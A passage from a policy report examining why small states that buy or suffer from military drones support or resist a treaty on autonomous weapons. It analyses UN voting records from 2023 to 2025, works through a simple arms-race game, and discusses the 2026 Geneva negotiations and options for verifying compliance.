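Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan formally favour a treaty as members of the African Group, which told the CCW's expert group in 2021 that it wanted a binding instrument with rules to ensure meaningful human control. But the African Group has more than 50 members, so its statement shows little about any one of them. In December 2023 Mali was one of only four states, with Russia, Belarus and India, to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Its military government was relying on Russian fighters at the time, and that alliance probably influenced its vote more than any view about drones did.

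Nigeria is a better example of a government that buys drones and supports rules in its own name. It joined Costa Rica, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and nine others in a submission to the UN General Assembly calling for treaty negotiations as soon as possible. In November 2025, Nigeria, Angola, Hungary and Mozambique joined the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, bringing the total to 46 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

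Nigeria has also bought Chinese and Turkish armed drones for its long war against jihadists and bandits. In December 2023, an army drone killed at least 85 civilians at a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri. The army said it had mistaken them for bandits.

Nigeria can consistently seek a treaty on autonomous weapons while using armed drones, since its drones have operators. But human control did not protect civilians at Tudun Biri, where the people controlling the drone looked at the crowd and still attacked it. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would not have prevented the mistake unless it also set standards for what an operator must know before firing.

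### Pakistan

Pakistan has been a target of drones for longer than almost any other state that supports a treaty, and it also buys drones. It only marginally counts as a small state because it has nuclear weapons.

In May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. By then American drones had been attacking militants in its north-western border areas for nine years. The campaign lasted until 2018, and its more than 400 strikes killed at least 2,000 people, hundreds of them civilians. Pakistani governments condemned the strikes in public but for years privately tolerated and sometimes assisted them.

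Pakistan's 2024 submission still reflects that experience. In it, Pakistan warned that autonomous weapons would encourage "anonymous and clandestine operations, such as targeted killings in foreign territories". The American drones had remote pilots, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped those strikes. Pakistan objected that a foreign state could kill people on its territory without risking its own soldiers. This had been possible since 2004, and autonomy might make it easier.

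India is now the more important reason. The submission warns against weapons that act at machine speed in tense regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents". This almost certainly refers to March 2022, when India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan told the UN in 2025 that relying on AI in nuclear command could lead to miscalculation and catastrophe, and urged every nuclear state to keep meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan has an obvious interest in that rule because Indian missiles could reach it within minutes.

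India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, using more drones than in any of their earlier clashes. India sent Israeli Harops, the loitering munition that Azerbaijan had used against Armenia, and said it had attacked air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. Pakistan said that it had shot down 77 Indian drones. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, some of them Turkish Songars, which are small armed quadcopters. Each side had reason to exaggerate the other's attack and its own success against it. It isn't publicly known whether the Harop at Lahore homed in on the radar's signal or followed an operator's commands.

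Pakistan's proposed treaty can be tested against that attack, because it is unusually detailed. It would ban autonomous weapons that decide to use force without human control and in ways that a user cannot understand, predict and explain. It would also ban any whose effects nobody can limit as the law of war requires. The remaining weapons would be subject to restrictions, which include these:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, which rules out people.
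- They could operate only in areas without a concentration of civilians, and for a limited time.
- A person would have to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off at every stage.
- The weapon could not change its own targeting parameters without a person's approval.

An air-defence radar is clearly a military object, so the first rule would allow a Harop to attack one by itself. But Lahore has more than ten million inhabitants, and if the radar stood anywhere near them, the second rule would require an operator to make the attack. India could still destroy the radar, but it would have to keep a working link to the Harop. So Pakistan's proposal would have restricted something India may actually have done, which isn't true of most of the drone attacks described so far.

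A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict Pakistan's own drones much less, because they all have remote pilots. Pakistan began using its own armed drone, the Burraq, in 2015, and has since acquired Chinese Wing Loong IIs and CH-4s and Turkish TB2s and Akincis. The fighting with India in 2025 gave Pakistan a reason to buy more, but it can't have caused the earlier purchases, which began long before.

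Pakistan also runs little risk of being bound by a treaty that doesn't bind India. It calls the CCW's expert group the most appropriate forum, and negotiations there can't begin without the consent of India, a persistent opponent of a treaty. Pakistan's position could still be sincere, since it has held it since 2013 and a treaty that bound both countries would help Pakistan, the poorer of the two, avoid an arms race. But it has not offered to accept a treaty's limits before India does.

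### Conviction or low cost

The coalition's support for a treaty has two common explanations. One is that these governments believe machines should not decide whom to kill, or that the weapons will make the world more dangerous. The other is that they would give up little under a treaty, since they can't build such weapons and don't expect to need them. Costa Rica's support fits both explanations, because a country without an army would give up nothing whatever it believed. To tell the explanations apart, we have to look at how much work a government does for a treaty and what it asks to keep.

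Most of the coalition's 130 members have no advanced arms industry and would give up little under a treaty, which explains well why the coalition is so large. Opposition is concentrated among states that do have such an industry, such as the United States, Russia, Israel and India. The same explanation fits the withdrawals of Russia's neighbours from the mine ban. Their governments may have been sincere when they joined, but they withdrew when giving up mines became a greater sacrifice.

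Having nothing to lose explains the leading states much less well. A state with no other motive could simply vote in favour each year. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone also hosted conferences and helped write resolutions, although their small diplomatic services had other work to do. Costa Rica kept asking for a binding treaty even while the United States, on which its security largely depends, resisted one. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have done similar work through several campaigns over decades, which is hard to explain by indifference. Ambition may be part of the reason, since disarmament offers a small foreign ministry more influence than almost any other subject. But ambition would not explain why these states chose disarmament over other popular causes.

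The argument that states seek a treaty because they would give up little is also hard to apply to states that have something to lose. Stop Killer Robots observes that the 46 states ready to negotiate in 2025 included some that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. The campaign wants the coalition to look broad, but Brazil and Nigeria, for example, have substantial armed forces and could plausibly want such weapons. Even these states may not have to give up much, because nobody knows yet what a treaty would prohibit, and being ready to negotiate commits them to less than accepting the result would.

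Submissions that ask for exceptions are more informative because they show where a government expects a treaty to harm its interests. Sierra Leone wants regional standards for the "procurement, transfer, and deployment" of automated weapons, which would be needed only if some West African states were going to buy them. The Philippines is the most revealing case. It counts as a small state here because it is far weaker than China, its rival in the South China Sea, though it is allied with the United States and has not fought a drone war against China.

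The Philippines hosted the Manila meeting and argued that human dignity is inviolable, whatever the legal rules on accountability. It also asked states to treat automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences as a separate category, arguing that interceptors respond to attacks and do not start them. Its support for a treaty looks sincere, but that category covers the autonomous weapons it would most need in a war with China.

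## Comparing the cases: does loss predict arming or support for rules?

Armenia and Ukraine have both lost heavily to drones. In December 2024 Armenia voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, while Ukraine abstained. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had no drone losses, also abstained. But the Assembly has considered the subject every year since 2023, so there is more than one vote to compare.

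### The totals

The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on each resolution in early November. The full Assembly votes on the same text in December.

| Year | First Committee: yes, no, abstained | Assembly: yes, no, abstained | Did not vote in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | 26 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | 9 |
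| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | 16 |

The Assembly's figures come from its own records, and the committee's come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The total in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* matches no earlier year, so it is presumably from the committee's vote in autumn 2026. Individual states' votes can't be determined from a total, so the comparison below stops at 2025.

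Most of the rise from 152 to 166 votes in favour came from higher attendance rather than growing support. The 2023 vote fell on 22 December, and 26 states missed it. Among states that voted, 91 percent were in favour in 2023, 90 percent in 2024 and 93 percent in 2025. The committee's count fell from 164 to 156 because eight fewer states voted.

A missing vote does not mean opposition either. Sierra Leone did not vote in 2023, but four months later it hosted the Freetown conference, and in 2025 it co-sponsored the resolution.

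### The states side by side

| State | Losses to drones | Main threat | Known autonomy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | heavy, 2020 | Azerbaijan | radar-hunting munition, operator's role unclear | yes | yes | co-sponsor |
| Azerbaijan | slight | Armenia, much weaker | Harop, which can home on radars | no vote | no vote | yes or absent |
| Ukraine | very heavy, since 2022 | Russia | onboard guidance; one reported autonomous test | yes | abstained | yes or absent |
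| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | none in war | Russia | none known | yes | abstained | yes or absent |
| Romania | none in war | Russia | guided interceptors | yes | abstained | yes or absent |
| Poland | none in war | Russia | guided interceptors | yes | abstained | abstained |
| Finland | none in war | Russia | none known | yes | yes | yes or absent |
| Saudi Arabia | oil plants, 2019 and 2026 | Iran, Houthis | automatic modes in air defence | abstained | abstained | abstained |
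| UAE | Abu Dhabi 2022; heavy attacks 2026 | Iran | automatic modes in air defence | abstained | yes | yes or absent |
| Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar | 2026 | Iran | automatic modes in air defence | yes | yes | yes or absent |
| Pakistan | American strikes to 2018; India 2025 | India | none known | yes | yes | yes or absent |
| Philippines | none | China | none known | yes | yes | co-sponsor |
| Sudan | heavy, since 2023 | Rapid Support Forces | none known | yes | yes | yes or absent |
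| Ethiopia, Nigeria | few | insurgents | none known | yes | yes | yes or absent |
| Mali | some | insurgents | none known | no | yes | yes or absent |
| Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland, New Zealand | none | none | none known | yes | yes | co-sponsors |

The last column is vague because the United Nations account of the 2025 vote does not list the states in favour, but any state it does not name is much more likely to have voted yes than to have been absent. At the same meeting, Ukraine was the only state to abstain on one resolution about outer space, and it voted against another, so its delegate was evidently present and very probably voted yes on autonomous weapons.

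Azerbaijan's position is harder to guess. It recorded no vote in 2023 or 2024, but it doesn't avoid the subject altogether. In 2025 it voted in committee for a separate resolution on military AI, according to United Nations records.

Besides voting on the 2025 draft, Armenia sponsored it. Austria, Costa Rica and 19 other states had put the draft forward, and the UN General Assembly lists Armenia among ten states that joined as sponsors later. None of the other states in the table with heavy drone losses sponsored it. This is the best evidence in the voting record that a government beaten by drones may want rules, but it is thin, because Barbados and Vanuatu also joined at that stage without having lost anything to drones.

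### Loss or threat

The states differed most in the 2024 vote, so it is the most useful one to examine. By then six of them had suffered serious drone attacks: Armenia, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Pakistan and Sudan. Two of those six abstained (33 percent), as did five of the 17 others that voted (29 percent). With so few states, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

Among the same 23 states, a state's main threat predicts its vote much more clearly than a past loss does. Fifteen of them mainly fear another state, and seven of those abstained. The other eight fear insurgents or nobody in particular, and all eight voted yes.

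However, this pattern comes almost entirely from states near Russia. Of the seven states in the table that fear Russia, six abstained. Of the eight that fear a different adversary, only Saudi Arabia did. Finland voted yes despite its long border with Russia, as did Georgia and Moldova, where Russia keeps troops and which have no alliance to protect them. Moldova co-sponsored the resolution a year later.

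The six governments that abstained probably didn't decide independently either, because they consult one another constantly about Russia. If they agreed on a position beforehand, their abstentions count as one observation in the comparison rather than six.

Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that threat explains the votes. All seven states feared Russia in 2023, when they all voted yes, and they still feared it in 2025, when only Poland abstained. Because the threat hardly changed, it can't account for the changes in the votes. The move to New York in the 2024 text, and back to Geneva in 2025, is a more plausible explanation. Threat could still matter indirectly, if Russia's neighbours care more than others about having Russia take part in the talks. But it would then affect which forum a government prefers, and we could infer little from it about whether that government wants the weapons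 restricted.

Before 2026, drones had done serious damage in two Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not in Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or Oman. In 2023 the two that had been hit abstained and the other four voted yes. Their losses may have made the two wary of rules, but so may their arms industries, which are the largest of the six. The UAE then voted yes in 2024, though its losses had not changed. Iran's attacks of 2026 came after all three votes in the table, so they can't explain any of them.

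The autonomy of a state's weapons predicts its votes no better. Armenia may own a weapon that selects its own targets, and it has supported every resolution. Ukraine uses onboard guidance more widely than any other state in the table, and it has abstained once. Saudi Arabia has abstained three times, while Kuwait, which has similar air defences, has voted yes at least twice.

### What allies explain

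Ukraine depends heavily on American support, and a weak state may vote as its protector does, but the two countries have not always voted alike. Both voted yes in 2023. In 2024 the United States voted yes and Ukraine abstained, and in 2025 the United States voted no and Ukraine very probably voted yes. If Washington pressed Ukraine to follow its lead, the pressure failed in 2024 and probably again in 2025.

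Mali's record also makes Russian influence look weaker than Mali's first vote suggested. In 2024 Mali voted yes and Russia again voted no, although Russian fighters were still supporting Mali's army. Either Russia was no longer asking Mali to vote with it, or Mali was no longer complying.

Pressure may still matter when it leaves no trace, as when a delegate stays out of the room. It is also hard to tell from agreement. Belarus, for example, always votes with Russia and might do so without being told to.

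### How much a yes vote means

The American record also shows that a state can vote yes without supporting a treaty. The United States did so twice while promoting a political declaration instead, and it is unknown how many other opponents of binding rules also voted yes.

The votes on single paragraphs in 2025 were a slightly harder test. The United States, Iran and Russia had asked for separate votes, and the Assembly held eleven. Reaching Critical Will records that the paragraph that looks ahead to "future negotiations" passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. That was 26 fewer yes votes than the whole resolution received, but 20 states that voted on the whole did not vote on this paragraph. The other ten paragraphs got between 140 and 150 yes votes on a similar turnout. So the mention of negotiations, the only thing in the text that points towards a treaty, lost the sponsors perhaps ten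 votes.

Governments vote so similarly on this question that we can't learn much about their motives from the result. If nine out of ten vote yes, almost any theory will fit the yes votes, and only the few governments that abstain or vote no help distinguish between theories.

### Studies of many countries

Statistical studies can include far more countries than a table of two dozen. The best-known one on who acquires drones is *Droning On*, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz (2017). They collected data on the spread of drones between 1994 and 2011 and tested which characteristics of a country were associated with seeking or having them. They found that states facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and that technical capacity strongly affected which states could obtain advanced ones.

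The first finding fits the cases: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Pakistan and Nigeria all had a dispute or an insurgency, and all bought drones. The second finding is probably out of date. Until 2011 few countries exported armed drones, so a state that wanted them often had to build its own. China and Turkey have since sold them to governments that could not have made them. The data also end nine years before Armenia's defeat and cover all drones, most of which were unarmed.

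Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots* (2021) examines which kinds of state want autonomous weapons prohibited. He treats a ban as preventive arms control, an attempt to stop a weapon before armies depend on it. Only about 30 states were calling for a ban when he did the research, while 130 supported a binding instrument by 2026, so the traits that distinguished early supporters may not distinguish current ones. The article was also published too soon after the 2020 war to reflect any change in Armenia's policy.

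*The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a more recent master's thesis at Duke University, deals with small states directly. It defines a small state by the size of its military, much as this report does. Hung combined two databases of international crises and armed conflicts, covering 2000 to 2020. Each observation is a pair of countries in a given year. She used a linear regression to compare weak states that had combat drones with weak states that did not, holding constant their type of government, economic output, overall military capability and alliances.

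Hung tested whether drones protect a small state by making its enemies more cautious, or get it into more conflicts by making it feel able to fight. She found no direct link between drones and conflict in either direction, but she did find a statistically significant link between having drones and having alliances.

The lack of a link between drone ownership and conflict is hard to interpret. Both effects could be real and cancel each other out. States also buy drones because they expect to be attacked, so even if drones deterred attacks, their owners might suffer as many as other states. The link with alliances is more plausible, but either could cause the other. Turkey was already Azerbaijan's ally when it supplied the TB2s, and the alliance helped Azerbaijan get them.

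None of this work measures what a state has lost to an enemy's drones. Fuhrmann and Horowitz measure threats, and Hung measures possession. Hung's closest evidence comes from wargames in which the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had military personnel respond to an attack on their own drones. The participants tended to calm the crisis because nobody had died, which would not be true for a state that had lost a battalion to enemy drones.

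Part of the reason is poor data. Hung notes that governments classify most information on how small states use drones, or never record it properly, and that the available datasets mainly cover American strikes on terrorist groups. Even with perfect records, there would be few defeats to study. Armenia's is the only clear case of a state losing a war between armies in which drones did much of the damage, and one case is too few for a useful regression.

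### A two-player example

Suppose a small state and its rival must each decide whether to acquire autonomous weapons. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly warned of "the risk of an emerging arms race" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). This example shows how one could start between governments that would both prefer to avoid it. The numbers are hypothetical and measure how much the small state likes each outcome.

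| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Small state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Small state arms | 2 | 1 |

The small state likes mutual restraint best, and its worst outcome is to be the only one unarmed. Let *p* be the probability, in its own estimate, that the rival holds back. Then:

- Holding back is worth 3*p* on average.
- Arming is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so when *p* is above one half.

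If the government puts *p* at 0.3, holding back is worth 0.9 and arming 1.3, so it arms. If a treaty that both countries had joined raised *p* to 0.8, holding back would be worth 2.4 and arming 1.8, so it would stop arming. Its preferences are the same in both cases, so it can sincerely vote for the treaty, which would raise its payoff from 1.3 to 2.4, while also signing a contract for the weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Geneva conference of November 2026 agreed only to more talks. A government in this position therefore has no reason yet to cancel the contract.

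After losing a war, a state may value being the only one unarmed at, say, −2 instead of 0. It then holds back only if *p* is above three quarters. A government that was 60 percent confident that its rival would hold back would have held back before the defeat and would arm after it. It would still value mutual restraint at 3, so it would have no reason to change its vote. This may be roughly what happened in Armenia, which rearmed after 2020 and backed every resolution. But the example shows only that arming and supporting rules are compatible, and Armenia had other reasons to rearm.

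### When arming always pays

Arming alone might be worth 4 instead of 2 to a state that wants more than safety, perhaps because it hopes to recover territory or because autonomous weapons would make up for a shortage of soldiers. Arming is then worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than holding back, however much the state trusts its rival. If the rival reasons the same way, both arm and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back.

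Reassurance would not help here, but a treaty with penalties could. If every violation were detected, a penalty above 1 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If only one in ten were detected, the penalty would have to be above 10, more than twice the best payoff in the game. Detection could easily be that rare if breaking the treaty only meant switching a software mode.

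The two versions require different treaties. In the first, a treaty without inspections might be enough if it made each side believe the other. In the second, that treaty would fail, so a government that wanted a treaty to work would insist on verification.

### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is the rival's own preferences. A much stronger state may not value restraint at 3. Russia might expect to do better if both sides have autonomous weapons than if neither does, because it can build more of them. If so, *p* is close to zero, and a treaty that bound only the small state would give that state 0 instead of 1. Lithuania made essentially the same complaint about the mine ban.

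The example also assumes that states meet only once. If they face the same choice every year, each can threaten to arm as soon as the other does. Even if arming alone is worth 4, mutual restraint can last as long as each government values next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. But they have to detect each other's violations in time, and a small state that could lose its capital in a month may not survive the first one, so the chance to retaliate next year will matter little to it.

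Real governments have more than two options. Under a two-tier treaty, a state could keep automatic air defences and give up weapons that target people, which is close to what the Philippines asked for. Much of what the table counts as arming might be legal under such a treaty, so states might give up less than it appears from the numbers.

States also have reasons to want autonomy that don't depend on a rival having it. Ukraine puts guidance software on its drones because of Russian jamming and a shortage of pilots, and both reasons would remain if Russia had no autonomous weapons. Mutual restraint may also be worth less than 3 to a state like Armenia, since Azerbaijan could honour the treaty and still attack again with piloted drones.

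Voting is not a move in this game, so a government that privately preferred being the only one to arm over every other outcome could vote yes as easily as one that strongly wanted a treaty.

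## The Geneva talks of 2026 and the prospects for an agreement

In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the CCW's expert group, said that governments would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. He also saw a risk that some countries would write a breakaway treaty if the CCW talks failed (Al-Monitor, 2026). His group had one session left to finish the text that the convention's parties would consider at a conference in November.

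### The September report

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, though delegates had stopped the clock and the meeting actually ended early the next morning. A week later, In den Bosch summarised the report for the parties, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the debate. The report describes autonomous weapons by what they can do, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, and contains some prohibitions and restrictions. It also covers the control and human judgment that an army needs to comply with the law, ways to reduce risk, and people's responsibility for what the weapons do.

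Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts to the draft agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer covers how states design and develop autonomous weapons, and it omits ethics and the references to predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable weapons. It refers to humanitarian law instead of all international law. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that also attributes the cuts to American and Russian delegates. The Post based its report on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

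Ireland regretted the removal of a requirement to repeat a weapon's legal review after modifying it. Norway regretted the removal of a rule that a person must authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets. These may be the most important cuts for the drones that armies use in Ukraine. A software update can let a drone with onboard target guidance search for targets, and if nobody has to review the update, the army's lawyers may review only the first version.

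Governments disagree even about the structure of the remaining text. France and Spain told the parties that the report follows the two-tier approach, while Cuba listed that approach among the things missing from it. Both readings are defensible because the report contains prohibitions, but they apply to weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, whose use would be illegal anyway. The Red Cross had wanted bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, but the report includes neither. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

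By then, 76 states wanted to start negotiating, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. Those 70 made up 55 percent of the CCW's 128 parties, which would be enough to open negotiations in any forum that decided by majority.

### Three timetables

In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. His plan would have taken a year longer but given negotiators 30 days instead of 25. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans. The United States reportedly wanted five years of work towards a non-binding text.

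Six days after Schialer published his plan, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee called on the CCW to move to negotiations. Russia and the United States were among the five that voted against, and either could block that move in the CCW.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the conference in Geneva. A clear majority still supported Schialer's plan early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) records how the wording changed after that.

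| Time | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first on the presumption that it would be a protocol |
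| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty, and much of his account concerns closed meetings, but Jurist reports the same outcome. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument, and only then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

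The word "negotiate" may have mattered least, although Russia's objection to it attracted the most attention. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the group could now fulfil its mandate with voluntary guidelines.

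The new mandate still goes further than the old one. According to United Nations (2025), the group previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now it has to write the instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a diplomat from a country that wants new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

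The diplomat's verdict seems about right. Even under a mandate to negotiate a protocol, Russia and the United States could have vetoed the result, since the parties adopt protocols by consensus. But the two countries would have had to veto a finished treaty whose whole text was public. Now they can resist binding rules by arguing about the form of the document.

### Why governments disagreed

In September Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, humanitarian law already covers the weapons, autonomy can reduce the harm they do, and each state should decide how its own forces control them. These arguments don't explain why Russia resisted even the start of negotiations, since no protocol would bind it without its consent. A likely reason is that a protocol would give other governments a standard for condemning Russian strikes and grounds to stop selling parts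 to Russian drone makers. The Russian delegation in Geneva reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The United States argued that the expert group needed more time to work out how existing law applies. It asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, smaller groups of legal and technical specialists, and voluntary exchanges about what each army does. The argument has some merit, because the group had failed to agree on when an army must review modified software. But the United States had helped to weaken the text, and it then cited the remaining gaps as a reason for more discussion.

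The seven states that proposed the one-year negotiation thought more discussion would achieve nothing. Austria said delays would leave each country to interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. Brazil and Ireland rejected a simple extension of the group's mandate. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if the parties did extend the mandate, and doubted that repeating ten years of discussions was worth the cost.

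The large European states were more willing to compromise. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work on any version that all parties could accept. Germany called the September report an excellent result given how far apart governments had been. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and keep military and technical experts involved. All three have large arms industries, and a treaty that restrained them but not Russia would be hard to defend at home. They also had a practical reason to compromise, because a protocol that the main military powers rejected would leave most of the relevant weapons unregulated.

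Smaller states that fear a stronger neighbour took different positions. The Philippines supported a mandate to negotiate and said that great military powers should not dominate the discussion. Pakistan told the November conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided. Singapore was more cautious, saying that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. South Korea, which faces a threat from North Korea, also stressed the need to include all the major states.

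Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states did not speak in the September debate on the report. In November, Ukraine reportedly supported, or at least accepted, a new protocol, which would fit its probable yes vote at the General Assembly in 2025. Neither position would show what limits Ukraine wanted in the protocol.

Counts of the treaty's supporters can also include states that don't actively support it. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports a count from midway through the conference, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Some of them may only have been unwilling to object.

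### Checking a software setting

Other states will want to know whether an enemy is complying with any text the expert group writes. Compliance would be harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers, which an inspector can count, because a technician can wait until the inspector leaves to install software that searches for targets.

Suppose an army has 100,000 drones, and 2,000 of them have a forbidden search mode. An inspector who tests 100 drones at random has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. If the army installs the mode only on the day of use, the chance falls to zero, however many drones the inspector tests.

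The alternative is to check attacks instead of drones. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. During an attack, the operator's control station records the video, the time at which the operator chose the target, and the operator's identity.
2. The army keeps the recording secret but computes a hash from it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
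3. It immediately sends the hash to an international body.
4. After a suspicious attack, investigators ask for the recording, compute the hash again and compare the two.

This would suit onboard target guidance quite well, because the control station can record the pilot's choice of target even if jamming hides the impact. The amount of data is no obstacle either, since Ukraine would have to send about 9,000 short codes a day. Persuading Ukraine to show investigators its combat videos during a war would be much harder.

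The scheme also has a serious gap, because a matching hash proves only that nobody changed the recording after the army sent the hash. The army could have staged the recording beforehand or flown other drones without recording them. Some governments would also resist any form of access. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September that it understood the expert group's report not to require states to share source code or training data. The report no longer refers to traceability, which would have been the natural basis for a duty to keep such recordings.

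Large-scale violations of an agreement would matter most in a war, and they are also much harder to hide than a single autonomous attack. To use autonomous mode every day, an army would have to write instructions and train thousands of soldiers, some of whom might talk. The enemy would also recover unexploded drones and examine their software.

### A ban on weapons that target people

A treaty could prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people and leave the rest to national policy. ICRC (2026) still recommends that ban, but it would also limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

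Costa Rica, the Caribbean states and Pakistan would probably accept the narrow ban, since their own proposals include something like it. The Philippines could also accept it and keep its automatic air defences. States that need to stop infantry attacks would find the ban harder to accept. In Ukraine, most targets near the front are soldiers on foot. A pilot could still mark a soldier and let the software finish the attack, but the ban would prevent one operator from launching ten drones to search a field for an assault group. An army short of both infantry and pilots might want that capability.

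The ban would also protect whichever side was attacking. As long as Russia sends small groups forward on foot, a ban that both armies obeyed would save more Russian assault troops than Ukrainian defenders. It would help Ukraine's supply troops, and civilians on both sides, but a Ukrainian general might reasonably think it would help Russia more.

Even armies that signed could find ways around a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A drone that attacks a truck kills the driver, but its target is an object. An army might likewise claim that its software looks for rifles or motorcycles, not the people carrying or riding them. Negotiators would need to decide whether any target small enough to be one person counts as a person.

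Testing the software wouldn't settle whether an army was complying. An inspector could check whether the software recognised a human-shaped dummy, but a drone that is supposed to avoid civilians also has to recognise people, so the test wouldn't show much about what the drone did next. Recordings of attacks would be more useful. If they showed a series of wounded soldiers in open fields, and there was no record of an operator choosing any of them, the army would find that hard to explain.

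### Duties that apply only between parties

Lithuania complained that the mine ban bound Lithuania but not Russia. Negotiators could avoid this by writing duties that apply only when both sides in a war have accepted them. Many states joined the 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare on similar terms, under which it applied only towards other parties and would lapse if an enemy used such weapons first. The CCW also works partly in this way, because Article 7 keeps the parties to a protocol bound towards one another even when a state outside it takes part in the war.

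Almost any threatened state could accept such a treaty. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states would keep all their options against Russia until Russia joined. The September report suits this kind of treaty better than the earlier drafts did, because it no longer covers design and development. States could promise not to use a weapon against one another and still have it ready for an enemy that had not made the same promise.

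For the same reason, the treaty would change nothing in Ukraine at first. It would matter where both rivals joined, as India and Pakistan might. Armenia and Azerbaijan could make such a promise too, but neither appears to be a party to the CCW, so they would have to join the convention first or sign a separate agreement. In the two-player example, a small state stops arming if it is confident enough that its rival will hold back. A reciprocal treaty could provide some of that confidence without exposing the small state if the rival refused to sign.

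Ukraine would keep something to bargain with if it accepted limits on autonomous weapons only under a reciprocal treaty. Ukrainian drones can reach Russia's oil refineries, depots and long supply roads, and Russia may come to fear software that finds targets there without an operator. If Ukraine gave up such weapons unconditionally, Russia would gain that protection without having to accept the same limits.

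The design has weaknesses in wartime. If Belarus joined and Russia did not, Lithuanian drones might have to tell Belarusian soldiers from Russian ones. A government could also justify its own autonomous attack by accusing its enemy of a secret one. Under the general law of treaties, one side's violation doesn't release the other from rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so negotiators would have to write such a release into the text. They would then need an independent body with access to captured drones and both sides' recordings to investigate accusations quickly, because the first disputed strike might otherwise end the treaty.

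The Red Cross would probably object to a reciprocal duty, as it objected when Lithuania and others used reciprocity to justify leaving the mine ban. But threatened states are less likely to abandon such a duty when war seems close.

### A treaty without the major powers

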